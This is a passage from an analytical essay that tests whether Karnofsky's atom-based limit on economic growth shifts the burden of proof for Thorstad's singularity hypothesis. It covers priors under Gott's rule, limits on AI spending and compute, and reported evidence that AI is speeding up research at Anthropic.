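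The share also depends on when growth ends. Growth that lasts until the atoms run out can't end in an explosion, but an explosion is much more likely if growth ends in 2060 because machines have replaced human researchers. This calculation therefore needs the share of explosions among endings in this century, and estimating that requires evidence about what could change growth in that time.

Even then, the table's figures cover any acceleration. A rise from 3% to 6% a year would end growth at today's rate but fall far short of the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. If only some accelerations are explosive, the probability of an explosion is lower than those figures.

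### An ending without a break

So far, the calculation treats the end of steady growth as an event with a date. But growth can also fade so slowly that it has no clear end. Suppose it starts at 2% a year and the rate halves every century:

| Years from now | Growth per year | Size of the economy (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.2 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 8.7 |
| 300 | 0.25% | 12.5 |
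| 400 | 0.125% | 15.0 |
| In the very long run | close to 0% | 17.9 |

With continuous compounding, all future growth adds up to 0.02 × 100/ln 2, or about 2.89, so the economy levels off at *e*<sup>2.89</sup>, or about 18, times its starting size. It never comes near a limit on atoms, and no century is very different from the one before. Growth falls by one percentage point in the first hundred years. Few people would call the slowdown in world growth since the 1960s a break in human history, and that was a fall of more than two points.

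Growth could fade much more slowly and still avoid the limit. If the growth rate halved only every 5,500 years, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>69</sup> in total, less than Karnofsky's 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. After a century, the rate would have fallen from 2% to about 1.98%, a change too small to measure. This scenario requires an implausible amount of growth later on, but it shows that a limit thousands of years away doesn't require any noticeable change before 2100.

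The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar slowdown in its 2017 essay. It supposes that world growth peaked around 1965 and will decline roughly as it rose, halving each time the economy doubles, so the economy adds about the same amount each year, nearly three trillion dollars. Growth is then 1% in 2082, 0.5% in 2162 and 0.13% in 2992, when the economy is 32 times as large as in 2012. The essay treats this as a simple extrapolation and warns only against being more than about 90% sure that faster growth will return.

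This weakens the reply's claim that stagnation, explosion and endless steady growth are equally remarkable. A slow decline in growth would be remarkable in a history of the next ten thousand years, because a few centuries of fast growth would stand out from everything before and after. But people living through the decline would notice very little. An explosion would be extraordinary while it was happening, which is what the growth-rate objection is about. Sudden stagnation would be dramatic too, but the atom calculation doesn't make a sudden stop more likely than a gradual one.

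### One of the eighty fastest centuries

Karnofsky also thinks this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, because growth at today's rate can last at most about 82 more centuries. This would not hold if centuries of growth alternated with centuries of decline, since the economy could then keep growing back.

This is a good argument that the present era is unusual. If civilisation lasts a billion years, it will have ten million centuries, and at most about 80 of them can have growth this fast. But the argument applies equally to each of those 80 or so centuries. If growth will end in one of them and nothing else is known, the chance that it ends in this one is about 1 in 82, the same 1.2% that the even spread gave.

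Karnofsky himself uses an even spread for a related question. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, which is about one in a thousand per century. That is close to the lowest figure in the table and, he acknowledges, about a hundred times lower than his own estimates for this century. He justifies his higher estimates with other evidence, such as how recently people began trying to build AI.

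MacAskill (2020) has a different reason for asking how unusual the present is. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, he considers whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live, meaning that they can do an exceptional amount of good with a given amount of resources. He starts from a very low prior, because there may be a vast number of people still to come. He accepts that unusually fast growth is a reason to think the present is special, but adds that this would plausibly make any time in the next few centuries as influential as today. He finds it much easier to argue that the coming millennium is special compared with later ones than that the present is special compared with the next few centuries.

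The limit on growth likewise implies that steady growth must end within several thousand years, but it gives no reason to expect that end in this century rather than the next. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) overlooks this distinction. The article reports that MacAskill's book also uses the atom limit, and it then goes straight from a limit thousands of years away to the conclusion that growth will stop, "probably within 100 years". Growth may well slow that soon, for example because populations shrink, but the number of atoms is no evidence that it will.

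### Comparison with published estimates

Economists mostly forecast that growth will continue as it has or slowly decline. Respondents in the survey that Davidson cites thought average growth above 5% a year unlikely, but the average can stay below that even if there is a late explosion. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 80 years and then by 30% a year for ten would average only 4.8% over the 90 years. Forecasts that considered AI directly were also modest before today's systems existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions one by Paul Daugherty and Mark Purdy, who expected AI to raise growth to only around 3% in 2035 in most of the developed economies they studied.

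Other forecasters have applied rules like Gott's to the development of AI. Karnofsky describes a 2021 Open Philanthropy report that estimates the chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) using only how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. The report counts from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Applying Gott's rule directly to those 65 years of failure would give 79/(65 + 79), or 55%, by 2100. The difference again comes from the choice of prior. Neither figure uses a limit on economic growth.

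Karnofsky also says that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at maybe 5% to 10%. That is within the range in the table but too high for an even spread, which would give only 1.2% even if every ending were an explosion. Under Gott's rule, it would mean that 15% to 30% of endings this century are explosions. Karnofsky thinks broad trends make an explosion plausible but don't strongly imply one, and his analysis of AI raises his estimate above 50%.

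## Applying the reply to machine intelligence

Karnofsky's limit applies to the world economy, so the probabilities calculated from it are about a change in economic growth. Thorstad's objection is about the general intelligence of machines. To use the reply against him, a proponent has to show either that economies and machine intelligence grow together or that AI development has a limit of its own.

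### Growth without smarter individuals

Economic history is poor evidence of how intelligence grows. Human brains are probably no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet in Roodman's data the world economy has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE. It grew because there were more people, who had better tools and passed on what they learned. So growth can speed up enormously without any individual becoming much more intelligent. Thorstad could accept that economic growth will speed up again and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion.

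In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek warns against extrapolating growth curves even for a single quantity. Life on Earth stayed single-celled and tiny for billions of years, and then organisms became larger at an accelerating rate, up to the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would predict animals tall enough to reach the Moon by now. Applying a curve for output to intelligence is even riskier, because machine intelligence has no long record to check it against.

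Intelligence has no agreed unit either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define capability as *e* raised to the power of this score, so those 16 points become a nearly nine-million-fold increase. Any claim that intelligence will grow by orders of magnitude depends on the choice of scale, though their conclusions about feedback do not.

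Because intelligence has no established unit, both sides have to choose a scale before proponents can show that it will accelerate or sceptics can show that its growth rate would be unusual.

Developers can measure a narrower quantity, algorithmic efficiency, which rises as they need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is a proper growth rate, but it measures training efficiency rather than intelligence.

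### From explosive growth to machine intelligence

The idea equation in growth theory implies that growth of 30% a year would take far more researchers than the human population can supply, and AI is the most plausible replacement. Someone who expects explosive growth should therefore not be surprised by a large rise in machine intelligence, since it would probably be the cause of that growth.

If *E* stands for explosive economic growth and *I* for a rise in machine intelligence as large as Thorstad describes, then

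P(*I*) = P(*E*) × P(*I* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*I* given not *E*)

Suppose *E* has a 10% probability, the top of the range that Karnofsky based on economic trends alone. Suppose also, for illustration, that *I* has a 50% chance if explosive growth happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The total probability of *I* is then 5% + 1.8%, or 6.8%. If explosive growth has only a 1% chance, the total falls to about 2.5%. Economic history can therefore raise the prior probability of the singularity hypothesis, but only as far as it supports an economic explosion, and an atom-based limit on growth that is 8,200 years away adds very little support.

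The 50% may also be generous. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, an AI that merely matched an average American worker could bring growth above 30% a year if it cost $15,000. The economy might then contain billions of machine workers, none of them as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. A proponent can answer that so many machine researchers would soon design cleverer ones. That is plausible, but it's a claim about AI research, and economic history provides no evidence for it. (Saying that so much intellectual work would be momentous in any case defends a weaker claim than the singularity hypothesis.)

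### AI progress that GDP would miss

Machine intelligence could also take off while the measured economy barely changed. In Korinek's two-island example, the AIs' technology doubles every year while human output rises modestly. This is possible because GDP counts only final goods, which people either consume or invest in. A new server farm counts as investment, but most of what the AI systems use, such as energy and maintenance, counts as intermediate goods and doesn't add to GDP. If AI systems push up the price of energy, real human GDP may fall.

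Korinek writes that the islands could go on like this indefinitely. Karnofsky's arithmetic rules that out, since an AI economy that doubled every year would reach the atom limit within about 250 years. But most of that growth could happen with little sign of it in human GDP.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way AI research could accelerate while the economy does not. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI can speed up its own development with narrow capabilities alone. These likely include programming and mathematics, because answers are easy to check. The economy could lag behind if better algorithms did less and less for broad capabilities. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine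 out of ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

Other models suggest that AI progress could quickly raise GDP growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, model the feedback between output and AI. Growth becomes explosive if AI can do 13% of the tasks in every sector, and 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The model leaves out the possibility that tasks only people can do will hold back everything else, though the four economists, who include Korinek, think such bottlenecks are important. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a similar model with added frictions, such as investors' uncertainty and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs. Even with these frictions, Epoch came to think explosive growth could occur in more scenarios than it had expected.

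The executives' answers are about real firms, and so far they fit a separation between AI progress and GDP better than a quick effect of one on the other. This makes slow economic growth weak evidence against progress in AI. It also weakens the reply, since a limit on GDP has little bearing on machine intelligence if one can grow without the other. An acceleration in narrow capabilities alone would fall short of the general intelligence that Thorstad's definition requires.

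### A limit within ten years

A proponent can drop GDP and apply the same reasoning directly to AI, because spending and computing power for AI are growing far too fast to last. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported from figures compiled by the Financial Times. Much of that money pays for data centres. Gross world product is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, or 166 times as much. The formula used for the atom limit gives

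*t* = log 166 / log 1.77 = 2.22 / 0.248 = 9.0 years

Growth of 5% a year in the world economy, measured in dollars, would add less than a year. A 10% error in gross world product would move the date by two months.

Four companies can't spend the entire output of the world, so the real limit is lower. The table also shows when their spending would reach 5% and 25% of gross world product. The world now invests about 25% of its output in everything, including houses and roads. The table's dates are based on a world economy that stays at its present size.

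| Spending reaches | At 77% a year | At 40% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of gross world product | 4 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 25% | 7 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 9 years | 15 years | 28 years |

People were already making this argument when spending was much lower. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had once thought it a fallacy to treat the present decade as special. He changed his mind because developers were increasing computing power at a pace they could sustain for only a few more years. He expected progress to slow sharply after that, so he thought machines as capable as people would probably arrive either soon or much later. In the same year, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing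 power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch expected electricity and chips to be the tightest constraints.

By 2026, according to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power had been doubling every seven months since 2022. Nine more years at that pace would multiply it by about 44,000. Better chips can supply some of this increase but not nearly all of it, so developers would also need far more chips and electricity. For example, if AI used 1% of the world's electricity now and its use doubled every year, AI would need all the world's electricity in less than seven years.

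Local opposition may slow construction before that. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. These cancellations are still small compared with the $725 billion of spending planned for a single year.

Money is a less predictable limit because the growth of AI companies' revenue has also been speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the total can grow at an increasing rate even if each company grows at a steady one. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of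 it. Hanson's sum of exponential curves speeds up for the same reason. Revenue growing 8-fold a year would also reach the size of the world economy sooner than capital spending will, taking less than three and a half years from a start of $100 billion.

Some gains come from using a larger share of existing resources, and these reach their limit even sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. That share can grow 100-fold again only if it is still below 1%. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the typical OpenAI researcher's use of these assistants cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August.

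A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, uses similar reasoning to predict a slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The post finds that this length has been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts at a task, accounts for a sizeable part of computing costs. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for such training can increase that amount 50-fold without buying any chips. Once the share reaches half, the computing power used for this training can grow only about as fast as the developer's total.

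This prediction is hard to check because the test can't reliably measure the best systems. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### What the nearer limit settles

For the world economy, the probability of a change this century depended heavily on the choice between an even spread and Gott's rule. That choice hardly matters when the limit is nine years away, because a change before 2100 is certain either way. Someone who responds "call me in a few thousand years" has misunderstood the argument about AI, even if that was a fair response to the argument about atoms.

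But the growth of inputs is what has to change, and the most ordinary change is a slowdown. Spending on AI can keep growing by 77% a year only if the world economy eventually grows that fast too, in which case an economic explosion would already be under way. Otherwise, spending growth will slow to roughly the pace of the economy. Young industries often grow very fast, then slow as they become large, and few people call that a break in human history. AI might still improve for decades after such a slowdown, but less quickly.

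A proponent can use the limit on spending to argue that an explosion, if it comes at all, is more likely to come soon. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. If spending levelled off and better chips added only 30% a year, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to produce a system that can take over AI research, the chance per year is almost six times as high now as it would be after spending levelled off. This is a sound reason to pay attention to the next decade, but it doesn't show how large the chance is for each tenfold increase, or whether taking over AI research would lead to an explosion.

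### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The singularity hypothesis needs AI to speed up its own development without ever more chips, money and people. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
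- The response of research to better AI is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra ECI point.
- The response of AI to better algorithms is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 7 points.

For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. The best available figure is an estimate by Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. A fourfold increase over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

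Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. The product of their three numbers is about 0.56. If it stayed at that level and other inputs kept growing steadily, AI would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)), and stay at that pace. So a doubling in the pace of progress does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

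The estimates are rough. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Later in 2026, evidence came out that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic has committed itself to stricter security if AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although these figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

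METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October, is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

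Estimates of the acceleration vary with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Cunningham and colleagues would expect a narrow acceleration. In a September 2026 post, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was and found no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. He wrote before METR's report, but both findings could be right if AI is improving faster at well-defined tasks than at messier ones.

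Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and planned to go public on 18 November, less than two weeks after the report came out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

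The redactions matter because a single jump and a lasting acceleration look much alike after only a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi grants that the released models alone could show one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Cunningham and colleagues explain how a jump could happen. If part of a training program runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that part's speed. Progress would be fast while AI made such improvements and would slow once it ran out of them, unless it also learned to improve the harder parts.

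Staff estimates of their own productivity have risen much more than the overall pace. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports were accurate and measured research effort, the newer model would pass the 15% threshold as long as it scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But the figures came partly from informal polls on a workplace chat service. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate such effects.

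A 12-fold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that research work must have sped up far more than twofold, because AI doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data. But a sceptic can accept this and argue that if a 12-fold gain in people's work only doubles the pace of progress, other bottlenecks must already cancel out most of the gain.

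Nobody has yet observed how fast AI improves when its other inputs stop growing, so self-sustaining acceleration remains untested. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, and better algorithms may be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which algorithmic efficiency is *A*, the computing power used for training is *T*, and capability equals the smaller of the two multiplied by *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until *T* catches up, so a limit on chips would stop progress however good AI became at research. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for why recent algorithms work best at large scale, that researchers expected more chips and designed for them. If so, researchers could look for methods that need fewer chips once the supply stopped growing. The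 limit on spending should show which explanation is right, probably within a decade or so, because acceleration that depends on more chips will fade when spending slows, while self-sustaining acceleration will continue.

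## Deciding whether the burden of proof shifts

Until that test comes, people have to judge the singularity hypothesis on incomplete evidence, and how much evidence they need depends on the probability they start from. The reply is supposed to change that starting probability. People conclude from it that steady growth is not a safe default, that an explosion deserves a higher prior probability, and that sceptics now have to prove their case. These conclusions need to be judged separately, because someone can agree that steady growth won't last and still reject the rest.

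### Weighing one improbability against another

The classic rule for comparing improbable claims comes from the philosopher David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this person was lying or mistaken, or that it had really happened, and he would reject the greater miracle.

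In terms of probability, suppose that witnesses would certainly report the event if it happened. Their report then makes the event more likely than not only if

P(event) > P(no event, but they report one anyway)

If the event has a prior probability of 0.1%, the witnesses have to be so reliable that they would report it falsely less than once in 999 cases.

The reply resembles Hume's rule of rejecting the greater miracle, since an intelligence explosion sounds miraculous but endless steady growth sounds more so. Hume's rule works because a witness is either right or wrong, so rejecting one possibility leaves only the other. But growth could also fade, or civilisation could collapse, so rejecting endless steady growth does not leave an explosion as the only alternative.

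The probabilities of a complete list of futures add up to 100%, so if a forecaster rules one out, the probabilities of the others have to rise. The table shows by how much, using made-up numbers for the year 2100 and leaving out moderate accelerations for simplicity.

| Future by 2100 | Before | After ruling out steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth close to today's rate | 60% | 0% |
| Slower growth | 30% | 75% |
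| Collapse | 8% | 20% |
| Explosive growth | 2% | 5% |

Ruling out steady growth this century would make explosive growth two and a half times as likely, but it would do the same for slower growth and collapse. Slower growth would still be 15 times as likely as an explosion. This is the largest increase the reply could justify by elimination alone, and the limit on atoms falls far short of showing that steady growth is impossible this century. For someone who starts with Davidson's 20% chance of continued exponential growth until 2100, ruling it out would raise the probability of each alternative by only a quarter.

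Thorstad's use of "extraordinary" is already comparative in this sense, because a claim can only have a low prior probability if its rivals together have a high one. But the result of the comparison depends on how finely we divide up the possible futures. The claim that world growth will stay between 2.9% and 3.1% in every decade until 2100 is very unlikely to be true, yet few people would call it extraordinary. A fair comparison has to use claims of similar breadth.

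Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly in asking for very strong testimony, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. But Hume didn't class frost as a miracle for the prince, since it lay outside the prince's experience without contradicting it. Growth in an economy where machines do the research is similar. Two centuries of data about human researchers can't contradict it, because they contain no example of it. A sceptic should therefore hesitate to treat an explosion as nearly impossible, but can still ask for strong evidence.

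### How much evidence each starting point requires

Evidence changes the odds by a simple multiplication. If *p* is the prior probability and *q* is the probability someone wants to reach, the evidence must be more likely under the hypothesis than under its rivals by a factor of

[*q*/(1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*]

| Prior probability | To reach 10% | To reach even odds | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
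| 0.1% | 111 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 8,991 to 1 |
| 1% | 11 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 891 to 1 |
| 10% | none needed | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 17% | none needed | 4.9 to 1 | 44 to 1 |

The top and bottom rows show the lowest and highest chances of an acceleration this century under different assumptions about when steady growth ends. Reaching even odds from the lowest chance takes about 200 times as much evidence as from the highest, so most of the dispute about the burden of proof is about the prior.

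Thorstad asks proponents for "many excellent reasons", and the table helps estimate how many are needed. Suppose that the reasons are independent and that each is three times as likely to hold if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A person who starts at 0.1% then needs seven reasons to pass even odds, and one who starts at 1% needs five. Someone who starts at 10% reaches even odds with two. If several reasons share an assumption, such as that a shortage of chips won't delay AI research, together they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent reasons.

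A low prior isn't always hard to overcome. A winning lottery number may have had one chance in ten million, but people sensibly believe a newspaper that prints it, because the newspaper would almost never have printed that number if a different one had won. An ordinary report can be extraordinary evidence if it would be very unlikely were the claim false. Evidence this strong is hard to find for an intelligence explosion, because most of the evidence for one is also fairly likely if AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

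The right target also depends on what someone wants to do. Believing a hypothesis requires a probability above 50%, but a government might prepare for a disaster with a 10% chance. Karnofsky asks how good forecasts of AI must be before people should take them seriously, which is a lower standard than believing them.

### Karnofsky's limited claim

Karnofsky's own numbers support his conclusion that the burden isn't enormous. His priors, from the Open Philanthropy report on how long people have been trying to build AI, are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He puts the chance of AI that can automate science at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. To move from the priors to these estimates, he needs evidence with likelihood ratios of about 1.3 to 1, 6.7 to 1 and 8 to 1, respectively. Two or three good independent reasons could meet these modest requirements.

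Karnofsky has a much heavier burden of proof for his bolder claim of a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. A sceptic can answer that this is one of a great many centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions. With a prior of one in ten million, Karnofsky would need evidence that favours his claim by at least 1.8 million to 1.

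Karnofsky reduces this burden by noting that people today must be among the very earliest if civilisation has billions of years ahead, and that early generations are more likely to be important. But even with his prior of about one in a thousand per century, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to reach a probability of 15%, and roughly 430 to reach 30%.

So Karnofsky needs evidence of 8 to 1 for one claim and several hundred to 1 for another. A reader of his essay complained that he tended to run the two claims together, since a huge AI revolution this century could be followed by even bigger ones later. Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ, and said the odds of this being literally the most important century were substantially lower than the odds of transformative AI. A proponent who cites the modest 8 to 1 burden in support of the singularity hypothesis makes a similar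 mistake, because that figure is for AI that can automate science, which might never exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice.

Some sceptics base their prior on the record of people who make such claims. Researchers have predicted human-level AI before, and religious groups have often announced that a hidden force would soon sweep society away. This argument is close to Hume's original concern, because it is about how often excited witnesses are wrong. Karnofsky replies that the worst AI hype was between 1956 and 1973, and that writers often exaggerate even that. He doesn't think the record justifies placing a massive burden of proof on well-researched estimates. That seems right, since a record of false alarms is a reason to trust someone's word less but has little effect on evidence that others can check.

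### Steady growth is no safe default

The reply does establish that permanent growth at today's rate isn't a safe assumption. This matters to anyone who rejects an explosion because they expect growth to continue at that rate for thousands of years, but not much to Thorstad, who had already rejected that assumption.

Thorstad says that nobody can justify a claim of sustained growth by projecting current rates indefinitely, because rapid growth often slows, as population growth has. He applies this to the singularity hypothesis, whose proponents must show both that machine intelligence is growing exponentially or hyperbolically now and that it will keep growing that fast through many orders of magnitude. A limit on growth makes the second claim harder to establish.

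This answer is strong because evidence can only change the mind of someone who didn't already expect it. Thorstad expected growth to meet limits, so the atom calculation gives him no reason to raise his probability of an explosion.

A proponent can still ask what Thorstad is comparing the hypothesis's growth rates with when he calls them "unusual". If it isn't steady economic growth, he needs another baseline. He seems to have one, since he says that many quantities grow quickly for a while and then settle into calmer growth. That baseline is a collection of growth processes rather than two centuries of economic history, so the reply doesn't affect it.

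But computing is a difficult case for the claim that sustained growth is extraordinary. According to Thorstad's figures, given in *Summary*, Harris's account of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings. So exponential growth has continued through more than seven orders of magnitude at least once, in a technology closely connected with AI. Thorstad can fairly answer that this took half a century and an enormous rise in research spending, and that intelligence grew much more slowly than transistor counts. Even so, the example makes it harder to call sustained growth extraordinary without considering its speed and what is growing.

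### Whether an explosion deserves a higher prior

Many defenders of an explosion don't use the atom limit. One reader of the forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cited Roodman's model to argue that world growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, and that it isn't extraordinary to expect such a pattern to continue. The reader granted that this doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence, but said that if the economy did grow hyperbolically, a very large rise in intelligence would seem "kind of boring rather than extraordinary".

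This argument is better than the reply because it offers positive evidence for acceleration instead of only rebutting a rival view. Its weak point is the assumption that the past pattern will continue. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the pattern would have to resume after more than half a century, and a forecaster needs a reason to expect that. AI that can do the work of researchers is such a reason, but then most of the support comes from what AI can do rather than from the growth curve.

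In May 2024, Thorstad answered a similar argument from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI in the comments on Harris's *Summary*. Sevilla wrote that even when ideas get harder to find, standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful tasks and people can turn output into more AI workers. He added that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history, and that China had grown by 10% a year in the 2000s.

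Thorstad replied that his paper was about the technological singularity, and that he was happy to leave the economic singularity to economists. He described the economic singularity as a fringe view that many economists are willing to discuss. He also distinguished accelerating growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, in which the rate has jumped to a higher level. China's growth of 10% a year was fast but not accelerating, because the rate was constant. He called it "deeply misleading" to describe accelerating growth as the historical norm, because the world may simply have moved from slower growth modes to faster ones.

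The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that moving to ever faster modes sounds very much like accelerating over time. World growth did rise from hundredths of a percent to a few percent a year, so "deeply misleading" is too strong. But a few past jumps don't show that any process is still pushing the rate up, and the data before 1500 are too poor to show how many jumps there were.

Under Thorstad's distinction, proponents would also have to show more than his own paper requires. He writes in the paper that prolonged exponential growth in intelligence could be enough, if it were fast enough and lasted until machines far exceeded humans. A proponent would then have to show that growth would jump to a high rate and stay there, but not that the rate would keep rising.

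Another commentator, Matthew Barnett, saw no real difference between the two singularities, since economists generally think technology drives long-run growth. Harris disagreed. He thought AI might automate most work without being able to overpower humanity, so evidence for fast economic growth doesn't support the claim that AI could overpower us without a further argument.

Harris's objection can be quantified, because the singularity hypothesis claims far more than a change in growth. The most generous estimate gives a 17% chance that growth at today's rate ends this century in an acceleration. If, for illustration, one acceleration in three is explosive, and machines come to exceed humans by orders of magnitude in half of those explosions, the probability of the hypothesis is 17% × 1/3 × 1/2, or 2.8%. Reaching even odds then requires evidence that favors the hypothesis by about 34 to 1,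 instead of the 4.9 to 1 needed for an acceleration alone. This calculation leaves out explosions in machine intelligence that hardly affect GDP, which would raise the probability somewhat.

So an intelligence explosion deserves a higher prior than one based only on the last 150 years, because growth rates have risen greatly in the past and AI could restore the feedback between output and research. The distant limit that the number of atoms places on growth adds almost nothing to this case.

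### Karnofsky and Vinding on the size of the burden

In a comment on Karnofsky's essay about the burden of proof, Magnus Vinding said the essay didn't engage with the best reasons for doubting a growth explosion, and linked to his own list of them.

Karnofsky answered that most of Vinding's list seemed to show only that current economic trends don't point to an explosion, which he accepted. If those trends were all he had to go on, he would put the chance of an explosion this century well below 50%. His essay claimed only that the trends aren't strong enough evidence against an explosion to justify heavily discounting separate estimates based on AI. The most promising counterargument he could find on the list was that many technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient, but he wasn't predicting that they would. His argument required only enough acceleration for people to develop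 something as transformative as digital minds.

Vinding pointed out that four of his six sections were about science and technology, not the economy. The number of new scientific insights per person has fallen sharply. Humanity may already have found most of the insights there are, in which case perhaps even digital people wouldn't produce an explosion. He also thought Karnofsky had overlooked his argument about doublings, which is that the slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century is unprecedented.

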